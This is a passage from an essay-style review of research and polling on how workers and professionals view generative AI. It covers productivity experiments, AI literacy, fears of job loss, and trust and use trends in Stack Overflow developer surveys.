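Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used tasks closer to people's actual work. In January and February 2023 they recruited 453 graduates who worked as marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff or managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email, which took 20 to 30 minutes each. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The other half signed up for a text editor unrelated to the tasks.

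Access to ChatGPT cut the average time on the second task by 40% and raised quality by 18%, as judged by professionals in the same occupations who did not know who had used it. Participants also enjoyed the task more. They became both more worried and more excited about what AI would do to their occupations, and their overall optimism rose slightly.

The two feelings are compatible, because a marketer who finishes a press release in half the time has learned that the tool works, which helps her that day but could hurt her career.

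ChatGPT also narrowed the differences between workers. Without it, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41. With it, the correlation fell to 0.14, mainly because weaker writers improved. Strong writers saved time but did not get better grades. The tool helped them but also made their skill less distinctive, which is the loss of standing that professionals fear. But Noy and Zhang report the rise in concern only for the whole group, so it is unclear whether strong writers worried more.

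When Noy and Zhang surveyed participants again after two weeks and two months, the changes in concern and excitement had disappeared. They treat the changes as a reaction to a first encounter. This is plausible, but the follow-up was a weak test of whether fear fades, because it compared the two groups and many people in the control group had by then found ChatGPT on their own. After two months, 27% of the control group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 42% of those given access. Concern could have risen in both groups, leaving no difference between them.

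Use of ChatGPT lasted longer than the feelings did. Two weeks later, about a third of the people not using it at work said it was not useful in their job, mostly because it didn't know their customers or products. This objection comes from inside knowledge of the job, and the experiment could not test it because its tasks didn't require knowing a company's customers or products. It was also about a system from early 2023, and Noy and Zhang already expected organisations to find ways of giving later models the missing context.

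Professionals may also avoid AI because others can see them using it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American remote workers to sort images with AI recommendations. Their chance of a contract extension depended on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, workers followed its recommendations less often and did the job worse. The AI was the same in both cases, so the difference came from concern about their image, not distrust of its output. However, this was temporary work, and people whose reputation rests on a skill might hide their use of AI more, or refuse it more openly.

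### Knowing about AI and knowing the work

If experience teaches people where AI fails, those who know most about it might be the least eager to use it. In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*) generally found that people who knew more about AI wanted to use it less. When the researchers asked four groups to predict the relationship, between 64% and 74% of each expected the opposite.

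Tests of 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions measured AI literacy, meaning factual knowledge about AI. In a nationally representative American sample, 1,006 people said whether they would rather have a human or an AI do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. Someone who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly leaned about one point further towards the human on a seven-point scale. Among 234 students, those with lower scores were more willing to use a chatbot for written assignments.

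In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI were more receptive to it even though they feared it more and thought it less capable, so neither fear nor a low opinion of AI's abilities explains the difference. Tully and colleagues explain it by awe. A chatbot's jokes and sympathetic replies can seem like magic to a person who doesn't know how it works, because they appear to require human feeling. Someone who knows that it reproduces patterns in text is less impressed.

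If this explanation is right, the link should weaken for tasks that people do not think of as distinctively human, such as calculation, because people are not surprised that a computer can calculate. The researchers tested this in their last study, again with about 1,000 people, and found that the link reversed. For those tasks, people who knew more about AI preferred it more.

The best-developed reply concerns the study of past use, in which Tully and colleagues asked 401 people how often they used five kinds of AI tool and averaged the answers. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the overall link between lower AI literacy and greater use, then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from image generators, productivity tools, website builders and health apps. The predicted chance of never having used the other four kinds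 of tool rose from 50% at very low AI literacy to 82% at very high literacy. For writing assistants it rose only from 27% to 35%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

For writing assistants, the link appears with the original paper's choices, but it depends on which other differences between people the analysis controls for. The evidence is firmer that people with less knowledge tried more kinds of unfamiliar tool than that they used any one tool heavily. The reanalysis covers only one of the seven studies, so it doesn't affect the results of the other six.

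Some studies find that people with higher AI literacy have a better opinion of AI, and part of the disagreement with other studies may come from how literacy is measured. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), people who rated their own AI literacy higher were more willing to use AI in social roles. People who feel familiar with AI may well like it more, while people who can pass a test on it are less easily impressed. The studies disagree less about fear. Among 1,482 nursing students, *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* found less anxiety in those with higher literacy, as Tully and colleagues did in their own sample.

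None of this measures knowledge of a profession. A novelist may know a great deal about dialogue without knowing how language models work. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that familiarity with a particular AI application tends to raise support for it, while some research suggests that familiarity with the task being automated may lower support. An early adopter who turns against AI in her own trade would fit both findings, since she knows both the tool and the work.

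### Which occupations people would give to AI

The studies so far mostly concern single tasks, but Friis and Riley (2025) asked about whole occupations in *Performance or Principle*. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, matched to the population on characteristics such as age and gender. Each participant rated about ten occupations from a list of 940, considering both automation, in which AI does the work, and augmentation, in which it helps a person do it. Participants gave one set of ratings for current AI and another for an imagined AI that does the job better than people and at lower cost.

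The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the imagined AI. Friis and Riley infer that most resistance comes from doubts about performance and should fade as AI improves. But according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article on the study, people had strong moral objections to automating about 12% of occupations, including funeral directors, athletes and artists. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, adds clergy, childcare workers and therapists to the occupations where better performance makes no difference. Even with current AI, 94% of participants supported augmentation.

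The survey did not ask people about their own occupations, which limits what can be concluded from the rise from 30% to 58%. A translator who rates data entry clerks and transport planners may stop doubting the quality of AI's work as it improves, but her own income is not at stake. Riley acknowledged the problem, saying "maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening".

Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about artificial intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, surveyed representative samples of 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. People feared AI more in jobs they thought required psychological traits that AI was unlikely to have. For example, someone who thinks care workers need warmth, and doubts that AI could have any, would be more afraid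 of AI in that job.

Fears varied between countries because people differed both in the traits they wanted and in how much they thought AI could have them. The same model might explain why professionals judge AI more harshly in their own field, since they may think the job requires more traits. The study did not test this because it sampled the general public, most of whom were judging other people's work.

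Moral objections may be less specific to occupations than these two studies suggest. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises research by de Mello and colleagues in which people's moral views on AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions reflected one general attitude. A one standard deviation rise in that attitude predicted 42% lower use of AI, even where using it would have benefited the person. People with strong moral objections would tend to avoid AI everywhere, so the translator who enjoys it until it reaches her novels probably isn't one of them, although she may still have a narrower principle about what translation is for.

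People give more mixed answers about AI when asked about their own tasks than when asked about other people's jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) had American workers rate how much they wanted AI to take over tasks in their own occupations. When asked how they envisioned using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. Workers who want help may lack suitable tools, or the heaviest users may be in occupations where workers have more reservations about handing tasks over.

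## What surveys of the whole workforce show

Polls reach far more people than experiments do, and many include questions about workers' own jobs. Most measure how threatened workers feel by AI, and few measure whether they trust its output, so polls can test only part of the idea that people's opinions of AI change when it reaches their own profession.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

Americans are much more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a random sample of 1,397 adults by telephone in March 2026, and 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. Among the 800 who had jobs, only 30% were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Workers were as pessimistic about jobs in general as everyone else, so retired people do not account for the difference.

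This gap between people's general and personal views is older than ChatGPT. The Verge Today's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence will destroy other people's jobs, not theirs* reports a 2018 Gallup survey with almost the same result. Two other surveys from 2026 also found a gap. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* surveyed a panel of about 1,300 adults, and Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* covered 1,533 people who had a job or wanted one.

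| Survey | Jobs in general | Own job |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup 2018, in The Verge Today | 73% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates | 23% worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, April 2025 | 56% expected fewer job opportunities | 21% of the employed concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 70% expected fewer job opportunities | 30% of the employed concerned |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | 58% expected AI to harm employment | 29% worried about losing their job or hours |
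| Ipsos, June 2026 | 67% expected AI to make work worse, by eliminating jobs and adding pressure | 6% of the employed expected AI to replace their job |

The size of the gap depends on whether the survey counts people without jobs. The Annenberg figure of 29% is a share of all adults, 30% of whom were not working. Among working adults, about 41% were worried, which narrows the gap from 29 points to about 17.

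Question wording also affects the results. Ipsos's general question combined job losses with greater pressure on workers, so some of the 67% may have been thinking only of pressure. Its question about people's own jobs separated the two. 6% expected AI to replace them, 12% thought it would make some of their tasks harder, and another 12% thought it would make their job less fulfilling. Workers who expected their job to get worse outnumbered those who expected to lose it by four to one. A poll limited to job loss misses most of the harm that people expect, including the loss of meaning that matters to professional identity.

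People can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and expect to keep their own without contradiction, although some see this gap as self-deception because not everyone can be the exception. If AI eliminates one job in ten, everyone who forecasts this correctly will expect fewer jobs, and nine in ten will also be right to expect to keep theirs. Questions about jobs overall and about one's own job also often cover different periods. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 71% of adults expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, by the end of which many of today's workers will have retired.

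The gap between expecting AI to harm employment and fearing for one's own job is widest among adults under 30. In the Annenberg data, 69% of them expected harm, but only about a third of those with work feared for their own job or hours. Among people aged 30 to 49, 57% expected harm and almost half of those with work feared for their own job or hours. A likely reason is that young people worry more about getting a good job than about losing the one they have. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports growing concern among Americans that people who want work cannot find it. In Britain, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that nearly six in ten people thought AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

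Personal fear is rising too. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology will make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. On a different Gallup question, the share who think technology is likely to eliminate their job within five years rose only from 15% to 18% (Fortune, 2026), so more workers worry about losing their job to technology than consider it likely. General pessimism has also risen, so the gap between it and personal fear has not closed. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

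People see AI as a greater threat to other people's work than to their own, which goes against the simplest version of the observation about early adopters. But many workers may think AI has not reached them yet. In the Ipsos survey, 34% said it was having no impact on their line of work.

### Whether people want AI in their own work

An Anthropic survey asked Americans about both AI's ability and its place in their own jobs. About 75% of respondents rated AI at least as good as humans at research, according to The Decoder. On most tasks, though, a majority wanted no AI involvement in their own work, and nearly half wanted none even on the tasks they thought AI did best. Doubts about quality don't fully explain this group's reluctance.

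Support is much higher when people judge other people's occupations. In Friis and Riley's survey, 94% supported using AI to assist workers. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the size of the gap between their figures is meaningless, but its direction is what one would expect if people are more protective of their own work.

Some workers avoid using AI for a skill because they worked hard to acquire it. Fortune quotes a woman whose colleagues suggested using AI to make their PowerPoint slides. She declined because "it took me time to hone up my skill". She did not mention the quality of the slides or any fear for her job.

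Other evidence is more favourable to AI. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), 66% of workers said they were comfortable using AI at work or would welcome it with more training. But workers can be comfortable with a tool without wanting it for a particular task, and the option of training makes it easier to agree.

The Quinnipiac poll also found that only 21% of adults trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier, even though the share using AI for research had risen from 37% to 51%. People who felt they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to trust it that often than those who felt they knew hardly anything (25% to 12%), but they were also more likely to be very concerned about it (50% to 31%).

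### Who feels threatened

In a July 2023 Pew survey, reported in The Star's *Workers most exposed to AI have little fear, survey shows*, workers in the most exposed occupations were not especially worried. About half of workers in professional, scientific and technical services were highly exposed to AI, but only 14% thought it would do them more harm than good. Workers in retail and transport, who were less exposed, were more likely to expect harm.

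Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, analysed four waves of Gallup surveys of American employees from 2023 to early 2026. Workers in occupations exposed to AI were more afraid of displacement than other workers, and the gap began to widen in the first quarter of 2026. Some of the change from Pew's findings may come from the questions. Pew asked whether AI would help or hurt people at work, and a programmer may expect it to help her for years and still think her job is at greater risk than a bus driver's.

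People with degrees used to be less likely to have this fear. In the 2018 Gallup survey, 15% of people with at least a bachelor's degree worried about their own job, compared with 28% of people with less education. By August 2023, after ChatGPT had shown that AI could do some office writing, Gallup found similar levels of concern in workers with and without a degree.

*AI at Work* (2026), the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative's analysis of an Ipsos survey it commissioned, found that 10% of workers earning under $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, twice the share among high earners. Nearly half of college graduates expected AI to improve their job, compared with 19% of workers with a high school education.

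The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports a similar class divide in a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries in spring 2025. On average, a third saw generative AI as an opportunity for their job, a third as a threat and a third as both. In Britain, 58% of people who identified as working class saw a threat, compared with 32% of those who considered themselves middle or upper class. Women and people over 30 were also more likely to feel threatened.

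The widest divide was between users and non-users of generative AI. In Britain, 48% of non-users saw it as a threat, compared with 21% of users. In Hungary, the figures were 29% and 16%. Florian Stoeckel's team at Exeter suggests that familiarity may reduce fear, but people who expect to gain from AI are also more likely to try it. The 21% may also leave out users who saw AI as both a threat and an opportunity.

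### Putting a number on the fear

A larger American survey points the other way. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 people from the research company Dynata's panel in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. About 7,500 used generative AI at work. The researchers asked people for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years, rather than whether they were worried.

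The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. Workers in more exposed occupations averaged 21%, compared with 16% in less exposed ones, whether or not they used AI.

Most of each average comes from a worried minority, so these averages do not describe a typical worker. Among people who did not use AI at work, 53% put the risk below 5%. The group's average was 18%, so the other 47% must have averaged at least 33%. Among users, 40% put the risk below 5% and 10% put it above 50%.

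The figures also look high compared with workers' estimates of their risk of losing their job for any reason. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which Hartley and colleagues cite, workers put that risk at 13% over one year. That would be about 24% over two years, so AI alone would account for more than four-fifths of the job loss workers expect. Expectations may have worsened by 2026, but people may also give a higher number when a question names a cause that is constantly in the news.

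Among people who used AI at work, fear rose with the hours they spent on it. Hartley and colleagues compared workers in the same broad occupational group, adjusting for age, gender, race and education, and found that each extra hour of use a week was associated with 0.322 percentage points more expected risk. For example, if a translator who uses a chatbot for 5 hours a week puts her risk at 20%, a translator of the same age, gender, race and education who uses one for 25 hours would on average put hers at about 26%.

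This link is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. The median user spent five hours a week on AI, so most users differ by a few hours, which corresponds to a point or two of risk.

The researchers also split users at the median level of fear and compared what the two halves used AI for. Their questionnaire listed 35 tasks, and these showed some of the largest differences:

| Task | Share using AI for it, high-fear half | Share using AI for it, low-fear half |
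|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

Hartley and colleagues attribute both patterns to what workers learn by watching AI do tasks. A manager who has a chatbot tidy her emails sees it speed up a side task, and she remains necessary. A programmer who watches it write working code sees that it can do what her employer pays her for. On this account, workers become afraid before anyone around them has lost a job. The same learning would also explain why early adopters turn against AI when it reaches their profession.

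### Does using AI teach people to fear it?

The account is plausible, but the survey gives it weaker support than the figures suggest. From the second wave to the fifth, only people who used AI at work were asked about losing their job. Everyone was asked in the last wave, in March 2026, so the 18% for non-users comes from that wave alone. The link with hours of use does not have this problem, because it compares users with each other.

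The link is still a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. Workers who fear for their jobs may use AI more to keep up, or because a struggling employer insists on it. In the Ipsos survey, 14% of people who used AI at work at least a few times a month did so only or mostly because their employer required it, and another 34% cited a mix of requirement and choice. Of workers who used chatbots on the job, 30% told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that their employer's expectations were a very or extremely important reason. Hartley and colleagues use predicted rather than actual AI use when they study layoffs, because companies in trouble may push workers to adopt AI, but their analysis of fear uses the actual hours.

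The pattern of tasks is also less clear than it looks in the table. The researchers had to infer which tasks were central to a person's job because the questionnaire had no question about it. Writing is as central to a lawyer's job as code is to a programmer's, and lawyers and law clerks were among the heaviest users of AI for writing, but those who used AI put their risk at only 11%. Marketing agents, who also used it heavily for writing, put theirs at 38%, although the survey included only 14 of them. Software and web developers, the largest group that used AI for programming, averaged 26%, barely more than the 25% for all users.

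Some of the high-fear tasks, such as speaking and equipment maintenance, are odd uses for a chatbot. Careless respondents might explain part of this. People who fill in an online survey at random tend to tick rare tasks, report many hours of use and give a high probability of losing their job, which would create all these links without any learning. Hartley and colleagues used attention checks to screen them out, but these checks rarely catch everyone.

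Makridis's analysis independently supports the link between use and fear. Workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to say they were very likely to lose their job within five years. But the link was much weaker among employees who felt respected at work or believed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing. The difference in fear between frequent and infrequent users was 6.8 points smaller for those who felt most respected and 11.1 points smaller for those who felt cared for. The analysis followed the same workers over time, so differences in personality between workers cannot explain these results.

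Frequent users' fear probably depends both on what they learn about AI by using it and on what they learn from their employer about how the company will respond. If the fear came only from seeing what AI can do, their managers should make little difference. Gallup sells advice on management, so it has an interest in finding that managers matter. Workers who feel respected may also be right to think that their employer will keep them.

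Other polls do not find more fear among AI users. In the Annenberg survey, about 46% of working people who had not used AI in the past month worried about their job or hours, compared with 39% of light users and 42% of heavy users. But that survey counted any use, including home uses such as asking for recipes, which teach people little about their job. The Exeter survey also counted users in general, and it compared people across all classes and occupations, whereas Hartley and colleagues compared people in similar work. The Exeter non-users probably include many people in insecure jobs who would feel threatened by most changes. Even within one profession, knowledge need not increase fear. A survey of radiologists found that those who knew more about AI feared it less.

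### Have the fears come true?

Hartley and colleagues also tested whether the expected job losses had begun. They compared how occupations more and less exposed to AI had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI was destroying jobs, vacancies should have fallen more, and job losses risen more, in exposed fields such as finance than in less exposed ones such as construction.

Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI use on job postings or job loss. In occupations where predicted AI use was ten percentage points higher, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 points, from a base of about 1.1%. The results rule out a relative fall in postings of more than about 8% and a rise in monthly job loss of more than about 0.37 points. The researchers consider these limits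 tight, but they leave room for a good deal of displacement, since 0.37 points a month adds up to almost nine additional job losses per 100 workers over two years.

The result changed when the researchers measured exposure with a score from Anthropic. Postings then fell by 11% for each ten-point rise in predicted AI use, a statistically significant result. The researchers discount it because the score draws on how people actually use AI, and companies that are already cutting costs may adopt AI the most. Their preferred score avoids this problem by estimating which tasks a language model could speed up. The objection is reasonable, but it does not prove that the fall had another cause. Even with Anthropic's score, the researchers found no significant effect on job loss.

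It is also too early to say that the workers were wrong. They were predicting the next two years, which for those who answered in March 2026 means up to March 2028. But the data on postings end in February 2025 and the data on job loss in November 2025. Hartley and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether workers have foreseen a real loss or misread their own experience. They also cite studies that found losses among young and entry-level workers.

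A YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026, reported in Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, still found few job losses. About 3% had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6% had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% had earned a promotion they connected to AI. Dixon, a sociologist who describes himself as an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few had lost jobs.

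The survey covered only employed people, so the 3% will have missed anyone who lost a job to AI and had not found another. Workers also cannot always know why an employer dismissed or promoted them. Dixon's respondents had chosen to join YouGov's panel, so they may differ from workers in general.

Gallup found that 13% of laid-off workers had come from the technology industry, which employs 6% of the workforce. According to Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, American workers do not see AI as driving the cuts at their companies, even though technology workers use AI heavily and fear losing their jobs to it.

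In Gallup's February 2026 survey of more than 23,000 workers, as reported by People Matters, technology workers who used AI less than once a month had a predicted layoff risk of 18%, compared with about 6% for those who used it at least monthly. The difference remained after Gallup adjusted for age, education and industry. Frequent users are more afraid of losing their jobs but have so far been less likely to lose them. Using AI may have made them more valuable, or employers may have given the tools to people they already intended to keep.

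## Software developers: wide use, conditional trust

Software developers adopted generative AI early and in large numbers, and it now does much of the work they trained for. They also have the longest run of opinion data of any profession. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. Unlike most polls, the survey has separate questions on whether developers use AI, like it, trust its output and fear for their jobs.

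### Four years of the Stack Overflow survey

Stack Overflow's *Hype or not* (2023) reports on a survey taken about half a year after ChatGPT's release. It found that 44% of respondents already used AI tools in their development work, as did 55% of people learning to code. Of those who used AI tools, 83% used ChatGPT. When asked about AI as part of their own work, 77% were favourable.

Stack Overflow continued the series with its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). The figure for use in 2026 comes from *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), an article by Ardan Labs, a company that trains programmers.

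| Year | People who took the survey | Use AI tools | Favourable to AI in their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 89,000 | 44% | 77% |
| 2024 | about 65,000 | 62% | 72% |
| 2025 | about 49,000 | 79% | 60% |
| 2026 | 30,903 | 83% | 62% |

The share of developers with an unfavourable view of AI tools was 6% of 45,873 answers in 2024, 20% of 33,412 in 2025 and 22% of 14,428 in 2026. Stack Overflow says developers tried the tools and were disappointed, and its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) describes novelty giving way to "pragmatic evaluation". That would fit the idea that early adopters become less favourable towards AI once it reaches their own work.

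Most of the drop in 2025 may simply reflect a change in who was asked about favourability. In 2024, 60,907 people told Stack Overflow whether they used AI tools, and 24% neither used them nor planned to. The other 76% is about 46,000 people, almost exactly the number who answered the question on favourability, so Stack Overflow seems to have asked that question only of people who used AI or planned to. In 2025, nearly everyone who answered the question on use also answered the one on favourability, including the 16% who did not plan to use AI.

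Dislike of AI among developers who use it or plan to probably grew between 2024 and 2025, but by much less than the jump from 6% to 20% suggests. The 2025 figures include the 16% who neither use AI nor plan to. If all of them were unfavourable, only about 5% of the other developers were, slightly fewer than the year before. That assumption is extreme, since some people who avoid AI are merely indifferent to it. If a quarter of the 16% were indifferent and the rest unfavourable, the unfavourable share among everyone else would be about 10%. If nobody in the 16% had a good opinion of AI, which is also an extreme assumption, 71% of the other developers were favourable, one point below 2024.

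The 2026 figure is harder to compare with earlier ones. Only 0.5% of those who answered the question on trust chose "not sure" or "do not use AI tools", although about 17% of survey respondents used no AI tools, so Stack Overflow probably put that question mainly to users. Almost the same number of people answered the question on favourability. If they were also mostly users, the 62% should be compared with about 71%, and favourability has fallen after all.

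Stack Overflow's respondents are also self-selected. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the company promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. This self-selection matters more each year. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), and the number taking the survey has fallen by about two-thirds since 2023. Developers who now take their questions to a chatbot are less likely to see the invitation, so the remaining sample may lean towards people who prefer answers from other programmers.

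### What the trust figures measure

In Stack Overflow's developer survey, the share of respondents who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%. Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies "trust gap" in AI development tools* (2025) described the rise in distrust as a concern for companies, and Stack Overflow's chief executive called it the survey's key finding.

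Here too, the question seems to have gone only to current users in 2024 but to everyone in 2025. If no non-users trusted AI in 2025, about 42% of users did, nearly the same as in 2024. Some non-users probably did trust it, so trust among users probably fell somewhat. The 2025 figure is itself uncertain. The results page gives 33%, Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29%, and the 2026 results page gives 31% for 2025.

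When Stack Overflow asked developers about their frustrations with AI in 2025, 66% chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. A fault is obvious when code fails outright, but code that works on every ordinary input and breaks on the last day of February can take an afternoon to fix, and it takes a programmer to notice the problem. The developers' distrust is based on knowledge of their work, like the translator's complaint about the missed joke.

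Developers with more than ten years' experience were slightly more likely to highly distrust AI output than those with one to five years (21% against 18%). About 60% of the more experienced group were still favourable to AI in their work.

Professional developers' views of how well AI handles complex tasks barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Stack Overflow's commentary says the share who thought AI "struggled with complex tasks" fell from 35% to 29%, but those percentages match the share who thought AI handled them well. The fall reflects a change in the questionnaire, which added an option in 2025 for people who did not use AI for complex tasks or did not know. Excluding the 15% of professionals who chose that option, the share who thought AI did well is 34% in both years.

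For 2026 Stack Overflow dropped the question about accuracy. It asked how far people trusted AI output in their work and offered conditional answers, which 14,304 people gave:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
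| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents now had some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87% includes everyone except those who chose "do not trust it for most work tasks" or "not sure", so it includes people who would use AI output only for low-risk work.

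Suppose a developer has a chatbot write small pieces of code, tests each one, and finds a fault in one out of four. Asked in 2025 whether she trusted the accuracy of AI output, she would reasonably have answered "somewhat distrust". Asked in 2026, she would choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Her answer would have moved from distrust to trust, though neither her opinion nor her habits had changed. The 2025 question was about how often AI is right, while the 2026 question is about when a person will rely on it. People can rely on a tool that is often wrong if its output is easy to check.

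Trust may well have risen in 2026, since the tools improved a great deal, but these two numbers cannot show it. The new question is better because its answers describe what developers do. Nearly half trust AI on the condition that its work is checked, and only one in fifteen trusts it with important decisions.

Sonar reports that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always check it before committing it to a project's shared record. Many people would not fully trust a colleague's code either, and Sonar sells code-review tools, so it profits from worry about unchecked code. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to answers that people have written and checked. Still, some developers evidently rely on AI output they say they do not fully trust.

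### Which work developers hand over

Developers tend to use AI most for the tasks central to their work, which is where people who object to AI because of their work's purpose would be expected to resist it most. In the 2024 survey, 82% of developers who used AI tools used them to write code. Stack Overflow reports for 2026 that the most common uses were generating code in areas the developer already knew (67%) and debugging (61%). Only 20% used AI to deploy, operate or repair production systems, the live software that customers depend on.

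The 2025 survey shows the same boundary in the tasks developers rule out for AI. Among respondents who ruled it out for at least one task, 76% did so for deployment and monitoring and 69% for project planning, but only 29% for writing code. A mistake in a draft takes the developer some time to fix, while a mistake in a live payment system costs customers money, and someone has to answer for it.

Ardan Labs suggests that the difference lies in feedback, since developers can run code and test it against known requirements, while tasks that depend on judgement have no such test. In 2026, about 75% of respondents rated AI useful for implementation (writing the software itself), but only 35% rated it useful for communication, and 46% did not use it for communication and did not plan to. Some may think AI writes poor messages, and others may feel that people should write their own.

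Programming therefore fits the observation about early adopters poorly. AI reached the core of developers' work, and most of them kept using it there. The limits they set depend more on how much harm an undetected error could do than on which tasks they consider central to their craft.

### Do people like AI because they use it?

In 2026, 71% of people who used AI daily were favourable towards it, compared with 62% of all respondents. The gap between daily users and everyone else is wider, because the 62% includes daily users. If seven in ten of those who answered were daily users, only about 41% of the rest would be favourable.

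Using AI tools may make developers like them more, as they learn what the tools do well, stop asking for the impossible, and get more out of them. A smaller Stack Overflow survey, *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), fits this explanation. In it, 47% of weekly users named distrust of the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Alternatively, people who dislike AI may use it less, so the daily users are those who liked it from the beginning.

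In Stack Overflow's 2025 data, developers' opinions of AI were strongly linked to whether they used it or planned to. On a favourability scale from 1 to 6, those who already did a task mostly with AI averaged above 5, while those who did not plan to use AI for a task averaged 4 or less, whichever task it was. People who avoid a tool cannot have formed their low opinion through daily use, although some may have tried it and given up.

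Favourability did not rise as use spread from 44% of respondents to 83%, as it should have if use by itself produced liking. This suggests that later adopters started with a lower opinion of AI and largely kept it, as Rogers's work on late adopters would predict. The kind of work matters too. In 2023, website developers were more likely to use AI than people who program hardware devices, and AI may have done better on websites. Dislike leading to less use probably explains more of the gap than use leading to liking, but only a survey that followed the same developers over several years could separate the two effects.

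### Fear for the job, and unhappiness at work

Few developers told Stack Overflow that AI threatened their current job. In 2024, 12% of 36,328 respondents said it did, 68% said it did not, and the rest were unsure. In 2025, 15% of 36,000 said it did and 64% said it did not. The 2024 group again seems to have consisted only of AI users, so a change of three or four points means little. Stack Overflow's review of its surveys also reports that students became less uncertain about the threat between the two years, but it compares students' answers from 2024 with everyone's answers from 2025.

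These figures seem to conflict with Hartley and colleagues' finding that programming was one of the tasks more common among fearful workers. But Stack Overflow asked for a yes or no about the present job, while Hartley and colleagues asked for a probability over two years. A developer who puts that probability at 26% can truthfully answer that AI is no threat to her current job.

Developers were less happy at work in 2026 than the year before. Of 18,876 respondents, 33% were unhappy and 22% were happy, compared with 28% and 24% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. Stack Overflow links the change to rapid innovation and uncertainty. But the 2026 figure for unhappiness is close to the 32% that Stack Overflow found among 29,126 developers in 2024, when only a third of respondents said their company offered AI-assisted tools. Layoffs and a weak market for programmers could explain the 2026 figure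 without AI, and Stack Overflow attributes only some of the change in developers' work to AI. In 2025, developers ranked autonomy and pay as most important to their satisfaction.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

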